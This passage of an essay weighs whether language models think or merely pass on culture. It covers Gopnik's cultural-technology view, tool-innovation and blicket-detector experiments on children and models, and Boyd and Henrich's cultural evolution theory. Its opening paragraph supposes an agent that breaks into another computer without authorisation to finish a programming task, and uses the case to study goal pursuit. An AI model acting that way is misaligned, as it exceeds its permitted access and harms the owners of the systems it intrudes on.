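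Observers would also need to know why an agent acted, because copying and pursuing a goal can have the same effects. Suppose an agent that was told to finish a programming task broke into another computer without authorisation. It might have done this because the computer held something that would help it finish, or because its training text contained many stories in which programs break into computers. To distinguish these explanations, the developers could repeat the task and give the agent everything it needed from the start. If it then left the other computer alone, it was probably pursuing the goal they had given it, by a route they should have blocked.

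## The view that AI models pass on culture and are not thinkers

Sutton concluded that language models aren't intelligent. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether they are. In *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies*, a lecture to computational linguists, Gopnik (2023) said that intelligence and agency are "the wrong categories" for these systems. She groups them with writing, print, libraries, search engines and language itself, which all pass information from some people to others.

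Every technology passes from person to person. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who shares Gopnik's view, says in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that a specifically cultural technology changes how people pass things on. Farmers hand down ploughs, for example, but a printed manual changes how they learn to plough.

### Passing on and finding out

Gopnik's position rests on two contrasts, which Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) set out in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. One is between transmitting what people believe and finding out what is true. A copyist who reproduces a sea chart accurately has done his job even if the chart shows an island that doesn't exist, but a sailor who goes looking for the island will find that it isn't there. Perception and science are like the sailor's search, in that they use evidence to infer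 what in the world produced it and revise their conclusions when new evidence arrives. People both transmit beliefs and look for the truth, and the two sometimes conflict, as when children copy every step of a procedure, including the pointless ones.

Yiu and colleagues compare language models to copyists because nothing in the models' training is designed to make them seek the truth. They therefore dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, since it suggests that the model otherwise distinguishes true from false. They also say that a model's probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. A model might give "heads" a probability of 0.5 because nobody can predict a coin toss, and give a battle's date the same probability because its training data included too little about the battle.

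This describes pretraining well, but it is less accurate for a model that developers have also trained with a verifier.

Yiu and colleagues also contrast imitation with innovation. They use "imitation" broadly, to include applying what is already known to slightly different cases. Innovation goes beyond what anyone has observed or passed on, for example by imagining a new way for one thing to cause another. They admit that the border is blurred. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, without having seen it done. Societies need both abilities, because someone has to come up with something worth copying before others can copy it.

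### Markets and bureaucracies

Gopnik and Shalizi developed the view further with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, compares the models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies as well as with print. Like the models, these institutions create new summaries of what many people know and want.

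Suppose frost destroys much of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Oslo who has not heard about the frost buys less. The price summarises the circumstances of thousands of growers and buyers in one number that none of them worked out, yet nobody thinks the market is a person. But a price can be incomplete. The price of petrol, for example, may not reflect the harm done by carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues say that a large model is a similarly incomplete summary of its training data. It tends to be most accurate about situations common in the data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

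On their account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They think people picture a character behind the text because large social arrangements are hard to think about and stories about agents make them easier, as when people talk about what the market wants.

Shalizi adds a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with her, and "intellect", which is intelligence that people have stored in shared forms. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn it. Shalizi thinks that language models offer intellect and not intelligence. Ana's recital of Euclid's proof also draws on intellect, and we learn little from it about her own intelligence.

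None of these writers says that a machine could never think. Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, building and revising models of it, and designing new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do this, but they deny that large models do it or that making them larger will help. They also think that viewing large models as cultural technologies implies a greater potential impact, since earlier cultural technologies such as print and markets transformed whole societies.

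### Choosing a tool

Yiu and colleagues tested both contrasts with experiments. In one, 42 children aged 3 to 7 (average age 5.7) and 30 adults (average age 27.8) considered problems in which the usual tool was missing. The children watched animations of the problems.

One problem is to draw a circle without a compass. The choices are a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, and a stove, which is an irrelevant option. For the imitation task, the researchers ask which object goes best with a compass. The expected answer is the ruler, since people often use the two together and write about them together. For the innovation task, they ask which object the participant would use to draw the circle. The expected answer is the teapot, which requires realising that tracing around an object draws its shape, that the teapot's base is round, and that a teapot can be used for something other than tea.

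The scoring isn't perfect. Someone could draw a circle with the ruler by holding one end still and marking the paper at the other end as the ruler turns, but choosing the ruler for this reason would earn no point.

The researchers gave the text of the same problems to five language models from 2023 or shortly before. They gave each model each problem six times, once for every order of the three objects, with the temperature set to 0.

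| | Object that goes with the tool | Object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The result for text-davinci-003 is the best evidence for Gopnik's view. The model did worse than guessing, which would have found the useful object about a third of the time, so something seems to have drawn it towards the wrong ones. Yiu and colleagues say the models tended to choose the associated object again, such as the ruler to draw the circle. An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), reports a similar weakness in DALL-E 2, an image generator. DALL-E 2 drew common tools in use reasonably well, but could not show how an unusual object would do the same job.

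GPT-4 fits the view less well. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 was 9.3 percentage points behind the children, who were 10.5 points behind the adults, and nobody concludes that children struggle to innovate. The gap between GPT-4 and the children could also be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts it at about 1.7 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about 2.

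### Making a machine light up

The other experiment used a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Because the machine and the word are both invented, participants can't rely on what other people have told them.

Suppose a red block and a blue block together make the machine light up. Either block might be enough alone, or the machine might need both. A child who tries each block separately and gets no light has learned that it needs both. She also has reason to try pairs first on another machine of this type. Psychologists call this more general belief, about the kind of rule such machines follow, an overhypothesis.

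Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds who could explore freely worked out which objects were blickets and used them to start the machine. The researchers then described the children's tests and results in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. The models did not produce the correct overhypotheses. The article gives no percentages, but *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) gives scores for LaMDA. On that paper's scale, LaMDA scored 3.42 when one gear simply pushed another, and between 0.44 and 1.12 when it had to tell "either block works" from "both are needed".

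However, the children and the models did slightly different tasks. The children chose their own tests, while the models read a record of somebody else's. Some of the questions differed too. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, asked language models which kind of rule a new machine followed. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, did not ask children this because it is hard to get a meaningful answer from them.

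Even adults do much better when they run their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-wrote, tested 306 adults on a four-object version of the task. When the machine needed all the working objects at once, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. Part of the gap in 2023 may therefore have come from asking the models to learn secondhand.

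### What later models do

Samiei and colleagues removed this disadvantage by letting six language models choose their own tests. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of working objects and two possible rules, making 32 possible explanations. The table shows how often each participant or model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | All working objects needed | Any working object enough |
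|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than the average adult on both rules. When it succeeded on the harder rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that strong models still fell short of the "top" humans on that rule. But they define this group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it.

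The other models did worse than the adults on the harder rule, most of them much worse. GPT-5's 24 attempts were also repeated runs on six arrangements of the objects, so they are weaker evidence than attempts by 24 different people. The study tested no children, and earlier research found that preschoolers often infer the harder rule more readily than adults when both only watch. Beating adults therefore doesn't show that a model would beat a four-year-old.

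Good results may also come from memory. Yiu and colleagues found that some models' answers cited the group's own published articles as their source. Samiei and colleagues called the working objects "nexioms" to make the task less familiar, although a model trained on text about blickets might still recognise the set-up.

A harder version changes the machine's rule partway through. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, a paper under review from the company Amigo AI. They added software that guided the model through stages of exploring, combining, reflecting and checking. They also added monitors that watched for signs that the known rules no longer worked and sent the model messages, for instance that the rule seemed to have changed. These additions improved the model's accuracy after the change. But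 the programmers had written the list of possible surprises in advance, so they deserve much of the credit for the idea that the rule had changed. The software did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original tool task with models from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest study, Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems with four choices each. One problem is how to sweep a floor without a broom, and the best object available is a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose it, and its explanation was that a wig is not a cleaning tool. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to assess each object separately, it chose the wig every time and compared the strands to a broom's bristles. With this instruction, it averaged 85% on the 20 problems, less than a percentage point below the 100 adults.

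In a second experiment, Gjerde and colleagues raised the number of choices to nine. Adults then scored 79% and GPT-4o 71%, without the instruction to assess each object. Both GPT models also did very poorly on the problem of cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, which 80% of adults solved. Their explanation was that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Someone who has handled cucumbers may know that a thin, hard edge is enough to cut one.

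Multiple-choice questions may also make the task too easy. *CreativityBench* (2026) tested ten models on finding new uses for objects. The models often picked a plausible object but failed to identify which part of it would help or the physical mechanism involved. A model asked to choose an object for drawing a circle can pick the teapot without knowing that its base can be traced.

On the simpler tasks, the best models have therefore closed the gap that Gopnik's group reported in 2023, at least compared with adults. The gap remains for weaker models and on some harder tasks, and nobody has measured it again with children.

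### Whether the comparison with a library holds

One objection to comparing a language model to a library is that a library can't answer a question that none of its books addresses, and it can't carry out a task. Shalizi replies to the first point that a language model treats contexts that look different as similar, so it can respond sensibly to a request that nobody has made before. On the second, he argues that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

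Shalizi's reply about new questions is good. The price of coffee after the frost is also new information, so producing something new doesn't make a thing a thinker. His reply about tasks works only if the output is just text to be read. If software runs the text as commands, as in the reservoir example, the system as a whole pursues a target. Shalizi says that language models don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does, but a system like this one does. His description also assumes that models are trained to reproduce the distribution of human text. He notes that developers can deliberately train for a different distribution, and thinks the possibilities are huge. Rewarding code that passes its tests is one way to do this.

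Another objection is that something can be both a cultural technology and a thinker. A village storyteller preserves old tales and also has ideas of her own. Shalizi himself tells how Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, waiting for a computer in 1956, had Simon's wife and children and some graduate students act out their program. Each person followed the instructions on a card, and together they proved theorems in logic. They were parts of an information-processing system and could also think, although the program didn't need them to.

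Even if language models pass on culture as libraries do, it takes a further argument to show that they don't think. Farrell and colleagues give one when they say that the models lack the abilities of agents. But this is a claim about what the models can do, and it might be false of a new model. It is weaker than saying that it makes no sense to ask whether models think, in which case no experiment could help to answer the question.

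Farrell and Shalizi still make the stronger claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Yiu and colleagues are more careful, saying that their experiments aimed to find out which abilities can come from text and images, not to decide whether the models are intelligent agents. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the models' failures can't support the claim that it is a mistake to ask whether they are intelligent agents.

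A third objection is that the experiments tested particular models, but the claim is about a whole kind of system. Yiu says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that AI "is not an innovator", but the title of her article ends with "yet". Supporters of her view can reply that the theory explained in advance why systems trained on text would fail, so the experiments tested that explanation as well as the particular models.

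The theory also has to explain later successes. GPT-5's result is not a serious problem for it, since OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and Yiu and colleagues allow that some reinforcement learning systems may come closer to seeking the truth. GPT-4o's result is harder to explain. GPT-4o came out before OpenAI's reasoning models, and it matched adults on new tool problems with no help beyond an instruction to consider each object in turn. Yiu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may itself be a form of cultural transmission, so they can't easily say that GPT-4o learned to innovate from those ratings.

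A different difficulty is that the leading systems are now reasoning models, which may not be the kind of system Gopnik described. Farrell and colleagues count them as that kind partly because the models' work regularly begins with a conversation with a human user, but an employee's work often begins with a conversation too.

### What would count against the view

GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games already provides some evidence against the view, since the model had to discover the rules by acting. But it may have practiced on similar games, and a defender of Gopnik's view could also answer that games written by people resemble each other.

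A better test would use evidence that contradicts what people have written. After a model's training had ended, researchers could build two simulated machines. In one, heavier objects would press a plate further down, as expected, and in the other they would make it rise. The model would have to experiment with both, without a list of possible rules or software that prompts it to reconsider. Children would play with the same machines. Yiu and colleagues say that children can discover causes that contradict their intuitive physics, so the view predicts that they would work out how the second machine behaves.

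A system that only passes on what people have said should do well with the ordinary machine and badly with the strange one. If a model worked out both machines as often as the children did, and used what it had found to produce a new effect, it would be finding things out in Gopnik's sense. If it had been trained only to predict text and images, this result would also refute the claim that such training isn't enough for innovation. If it succeeded only after reinforcement learning, that claim could still be true, but it would be wrong to say that the large models people use merely pass on culture.

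## The view that copying is the foundation of human intelligence

Gopnik and her colleagues think that societies need both people who pass on knowledge and people who discover it. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson give much more importance to passing it on. They argue that people outdo other animals mainly because they learn so well from one another, and that nobody could achieve much alone.

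### Surviving on King William Island

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C, and there are no trees to burn. The Inuit who lived there sewed clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter opened one of its breathing holes in the ice, smelled it to check that the seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the gap, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

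Boyd and colleagues don't think you could work all this out for yourself. Their opponents, including Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, hold that people spread across the world because they can reason about causes and improvise. On this view, clever people invent a tool by understanding how it works, and everyone else then easily learns it from them.

The British explorer Sir John Franklin set out for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships, a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where Inuit had lived for centuries, and everyone on the expedition eventually died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had far more men to feed and their tinned food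 may have given them lead poisoning.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but couldn't make them. They went without for about 40 years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back. They presumably reasoned as well as anyone else, and knew what the missing tools were for.

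*Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, defines a cultural species by this kind of dependence. A species qualifies when the behaviour it passes on is more complex and better adapted than anything one individual could devise alone in a lifetime, however intelligent. Boyd and colleagues say there is no convincing example of this in any animal other than humans.

### A slow poison

Henrich's best-known example, from his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter cassava, a root crop that contains cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

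Suppose a cook saves time by only boiling the roots. The bitter taste goes away and nobody is sick after dinner. But *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a 2020 paper by Richerson and Boyd, points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over a long time. If her family falls ill years later, she will have little reason to blame the shortcut.

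Henrich says the cooks can't explain what each step is for. By Hills's test, they don't understand the method, since they can't work out what would happen if they skipped the waiting. They still eat safely, though a cook who trusted her own reasoning might not.

Boyd and colleagues describe a similar case in Fiji, where many sea creatures that people eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous during pregnancy. Taboos against eating these species while pregnant or breastfeeding reduce poisoning. Women in the same community share the taboos but give different reasons for them, so they seem to pass on the rule without an explanation.

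### Why copying alone adds nothing

In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying doesn't necessarily help a population, even though it lets everyone use a discovery that only one person had to work for. According to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, his simulations contained only two types of agent, individual learners and imitators. The success of individual learners was constant, while the success of imitators depended on how many other imitators there were.

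For example, suppose that anyone who fishes in the right place this year gets 10 baskets of food. An individual learner always finds the fish, but she uses up 4 baskets while searching, so she ends up with 6. A copier fishes where a randomly chosen person fished the year before, which uses up no food. In 2 years out of 10, the fish have moved, and anyone who goes to an old spot catches nothing.

Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the chance that a copier goes to the right place, averaged over many years. He succeeds if the fish haven't moved and the person he copied was right. That person was either an individual learner, who is always right, or another copier, who is right with probability q. So

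q = 0.8 × [(1 − p) + p × q].

| Share of copiers | Chance that a copier is right | A copier's baskets | An individual learner's baskets | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 8.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 2.9 | 6 | 3.2 |

The first copier does better than everyone else, so copying spreads, either through natural selection or because people switch to whatever works better. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, so their information about where the fish are is older. Copying stops spreading when 62.5% of the population copies, because copiers and those who look for the fish themselves then both get 6 baskets. The population average is then the same as it was before anyone copied.

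The average rises only temporarily, because individual learners get 6 baskets however many copiers there are, and copying spreads until copiers get no more than that. If the world were more stable and the fish moved only 1 year in 10, more people would copy (about 83% of the population), but everyone would still end up with 6 baskets.

Later models give similar results. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to Rogers's model and finds that pure copying still doesn't raise average fitness. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* uses a different game and finds that the returns from copying fall towards zero as the share of copiers grows.

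### How selective copying escapes

*When does selection favor learning from the old?* also reports that culture helps only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. Copying does neither in Rogers's model, because the copiers never look for fish themselves.

One solution is to copy first and search only if the result is disappointing. Magnus Enquist and colleagues call this critical social learning. Suppose that everyone in the fishing village does this and can tell straight away, without losing any of the catch, whether the old spot still has fish. Everyone ends up in the right place every year, so there is always someone worth copying the next year. They search only in the 2 years out of 10 when the fish have moved. The average is 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 baskets, compared with 6 before.

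This only works if people can recognise failure. The cook who boils her cassava can't, because the food tastes fine. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people can instead copy whoever seems most successful. If families who leave the solids for two days are healthier, and their neighbours copy how they cook, the practice can spread even though nobody knows it is why those families are healthier. This plausibly explains how the cassava method arose, but the evidence is indirect because nobody recorded the method's early history.

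People who copy like this also pick up habits that make no difference. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours. His is thicker and less tapered, and he ties on the sinew backing with a different plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait matters. A hunter who copies the shape of the best bow in his own village and the plait of the best hunter in the next one might make a better bow than any before it, without having a new idea.

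Copying also lets small improvements add up. Boyd and colleagues reckon that a small random change to an imperfect bow has about an even chance of improving it. If eight hunters each try one such change, the chance that at least one bow improves is 1 − 0.5⁸, or over 99%. If each instead tries a large change with a 1 in 100 chance of working, the chance that at least one bow improves is only about 8%. Copying lets hunters start from the best bow of the last generation and make small changes to it, rather than start again from nothing.

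Selective copying doesn't always remove Rogers's paradox. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) models people who prefer to copy others like themselves. As these copiers become more common, the accuracy of what they can copy reaches a limit, but selection can keep favouring copying, and the paradox can return.

### The tournament

Rogers considered only two strategies. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell and his colleagues, including Boyd, tested many more by holding a tournament. They offered €10,000 for the best set of rules on when to copy and received 104 entries.

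The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours. A few paid well and most paid little, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, every agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate, which revealed the true payoff of a behaviour that was new to the agent, chosen at random.
- Observe, which showed, with some errors, what another agent was doing and how well it paid.
- Exploit, which meant performing a behaviour the agent already knew. This was the only way to earn anything.

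Agents died at random, living 50 rounds on average, and another agent's offspring replaced each one that died. Agents that had earned more per round were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring normally used the same strategy. Agents gave up no more by innovating than by observing, so copiers didn't start with the advantage they had in Rogers's model.

Even so, the winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing, as did the runner-up. When the organisers changed *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. In a direct contest with the original, this version couldn't establish itself until each payoff had a 50% chance of changing every round.

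The organisers hadn't expected this, because agents often gained nothing by observing. In the first stage, agents learned nothing new from 53% of Observe moves, usually because they already knew the behaviour. Copying still worked because agents performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw behaviours that had already been selected. Suppose that payoffs average 10 and follow the tournament's distribution. An innovator can expect 10 from a new behaviour, while a copier who watches someone choose the best of three can expect 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 18. When Rendell and his colleagues changed the simulation so that copiers couldn't benefit from this selection, copying did badly.

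The winner was also good at judging when information was out of date. It estimated the current value of a behaviour as

w × (1 − c)ⁱ + m × [1 − (1 − c)ⁱ],

where w is the payoff it remembered, i is the number of rounds since it learned this, c is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any round, and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. For example, a behaviour that paid 20 ten rounds ago, in a world where c is 0.1 and m is 5, is now worth about 10.2. The older the information, the closer the estimate gets to the average.

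Rogers's problem remained. Strategies that did well in the tournament tended to have low average payoffs when everyone in a population used them. The population in which all the finalists competed also earned less than some of the lower-ranked finalists earned in populations of their own. The best copiers depended on others to try new things, and they could spread even though their spread left the whole population worse off.

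Copying errors sometimes helped by introducing a behaviour that no agent in the population had been using. When the organisers removed these errors, strategies that relied only on copying couldn't keep their payoffs high in populations without other strategies. *Discountmachine* still won against the other finalists, because some of them innovated.

### The wheel

The tournament's agents had nothing to understand, but researchers in Lille, France, tested whether people could improve a real device without understanding it better. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Students could set the weight on each spoke in any of 12 positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements.

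Two things affect the wheel's speed. It picks up speed more easily when the weights are close to the axle. It also gets a better start when the weights are uneven and its centre of mass begins high on the side it rolls towards. The two conflict to some extent, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to turn.

The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast. Someone guessing at random would get about 3.3 right.

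| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Average number of pairs right, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains had achieved most of the possible improvement. The students at the end of the chains knew no more about wheels than those at the start.

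In another 14 chains, each student also passed on a short written theory. This made little difference to the speeds or to overall understanding, though the last students in these chains understood the wheel slightly better. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they had less chance to learn about the other factor.

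Boyd and colleagues' view predicts these results. But the students did better on the test than they would have by guessing, and tended to try sensible arrangements instead of random ones, which sped up the search. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can improve things without any understanding.

The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that technical reasoning, the ability to work out what objects and materials will do to each other, drives the improvement of tools. They think people also need it to copy. Someone who watches a bow maker scrape a piece of wood learns little if she can't work out what the scraping does to it. With colleagues, they later repeated part of the wheel experiment and reported that understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels got faster.

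The two experiments gave different results on whether the students came to understand the wheel better. Even if they did, their understanding could have come from seeing better wheels rather than caused the wheels to improve. Technical reasoning is most useful where people can see or feel the effect of a change, as with a bow. It doesn't help a cook much with a poison that she can't taste and that takes years to harm anyone.

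### Copying needless steps

If people's success depends on methods they don't understand, they should sometimes copy steps that seem pointless. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested this with a puzzle box. A person first poked a stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear so that anyone watching could see that poking the stick into the top did nothing.

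The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children in Scotland with an average age of about four. The six chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, and a median of 59% of their pokes went into the top hole. When they then got the clear box, the median fell to about 6%. The six that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole, and continued to do so with the opaque box.

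The chimpanzees seem to have understood why the poking was useless. In separate tests, they usually chose a rake that could reach some food over one that couldn't, and they avoided a rake when a clear barrier blocked its path to the food. Some researchers doubt that the chimpanzees were copying actions even with the opaque box, because the animals poke sticks into holes anyway and may only have learned where to poke.

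The children copied the useless step with both boxes. The experimenter tried to make sure they weren't doing this just to please her. Children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study she said they could do whatever they liked to get the sticker, and left the room. Other researchers have since found the same habit among children in the Kalahari. It gets stronger with age and lasts into adulthood.

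Judged by this box alone, the chimpanzees were more intelligent, but a child who skipped every step she couldn't see a reason for would be in danger when preparing cassava. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more sensitive than chimpanzees to cultural conventions, so they may have seen the extra poke as part of how people open the box. The experiment can't show whether the children thought the step was necessary or just the proper way to do it.

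### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to Tomasello and Moll (2010), the three species performed very similarly on physical problems about space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social problems, such as learning by imitation, communicating with gestures and working out what somebody intended. This suggests that people are not simply cleverer than apes in general, since the children would then have been ahead on both kinds of problem.

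The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who took part in the study, thinks the capacity to share goals and attention with others sets people apart. In his account, teaching and working together matter as well as copying. A father who points to a loose knot helps his daughter learn which part of the job needs attention, while a chimpanzee watching another chimpanzee gets much less help of this kind.

The study fits the view that social learning comes first and other abilities are built on it. But it compares toddlers with apes, so it can't show that adults reason about physical causes no better than apes do. It also can't show that the children were born with their social skills, because they had already spent two and a half years with people who talked to them, pointed at things and played copying games.

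### Whether imitation is itself learned

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that children learn to imitate. When a baby watches her own hand close, or sees her mother smile back at her, she learns to connect the sight of a movement with the feeling of making it. People normally open their hand faster when they see another hand open than when they see one close, but Heyes points to experiments in which practicing the opposite weakens this tendency.

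Heyes also doubts older reports that newborn babies copy facial gestures. In a study published in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after an adult did so than after she did something else.

How much people copy may also depend on experience. Researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that a single, general process of learning from reward can explain many of them. If a girl does well when she copies her older cousins, she will copy them more. The difference reported in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* is hard to explain if people are born with a fixed tendency to copy.

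If Heyes is right, Boyd and colleagues may be wrong about how evolution made people good at copying, but they could still be right that people depend on it. In the same way, science depends on books even though children have to learn to read.

### Sutton on children

Sutton goes further than Heyes. In his interview with Patel, he said when he watches children, he sees them waving their hands, moving their eyes and trying things, not imitating. A baby may want to make the same sound as her mother, but nobody shows her how to move her tongue and throat. He also said that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

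A child copying a word hears the sound she is aiming for but has to find the tongue and throat movements that produce it, so she is also learning by trial and error. A language model in pretraining gets more help, because the next token in the text is exactly what it should have produced.

But by the definition used here, she is imitating if she makes that sound because her mother did. The children with the clear box could see an easier way to get the sticker, and they still copied the poke. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes most learning as a mixture of trial and error and help from others. An apprentice might watch a potter, make a bad pot, and watch again with a better idea of what to look for.

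Patel then brought up Henrich's theory. Nobody could reason out how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, he said, so children have to start by imitating their elders. Sutton replied that he thought about it the same way, but that imitation was still "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that what people share with other animals is more interesting than what distinguishes them, and that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

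Sutton and Henrich can both be right, because imitation may be a small part of how each child learns and still make a large difference to what people can do. Suppose that bow makers learn almost entirely by trial and error, but each generation starts by copying the previous generation's bows and then makes them 2% better. After 50 generations, the bows are about 2.7 times as good as the first one. Without copying, each generation would start again and its bows would be only 2% better than the first one, so almost all of the improvement depends on copying.

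On this view, we might learn a great deal about how an individual animal learns by studying a squirrel, but much less about why people have kayaks, because building them depends on knowledge copied from others over generations.

### Where the improvements come from

The Greenland Inuit had trouble shooting from kayaks because a kayak veered off course when they picked up a gun. In 1824, a well-known hunter called Jens Reimer began looking for a solution. He tried trailing a line behind the boat, which didn't work, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, modeled on the rudders of European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it anyway. They made their rudders badly and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that the hidden plates kept their kayaks steady enough to shoot from. Hunters kept making small improvements for the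 next 50 years.

Boyd and colleagues, who tell this story, say the hunters' most important step was an accident. But Reimer was trying to solve a problem he understood, and the younger men could tell whether their kayaks held steady. Copying spread and preserved the idea, but its development depended on experiment, embarrassment and hunting.

The same division appears in programming contests where everyone can see and reuse earlier entries. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* found that every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier one, and that only 3.8% were at least half new. Entrants strongly preferred to copy the leading program, which they could identify because each program had a score. The programmers presumably understood much of what they were changing, so the contests show how useful copying is but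 not that it can replace understanding.

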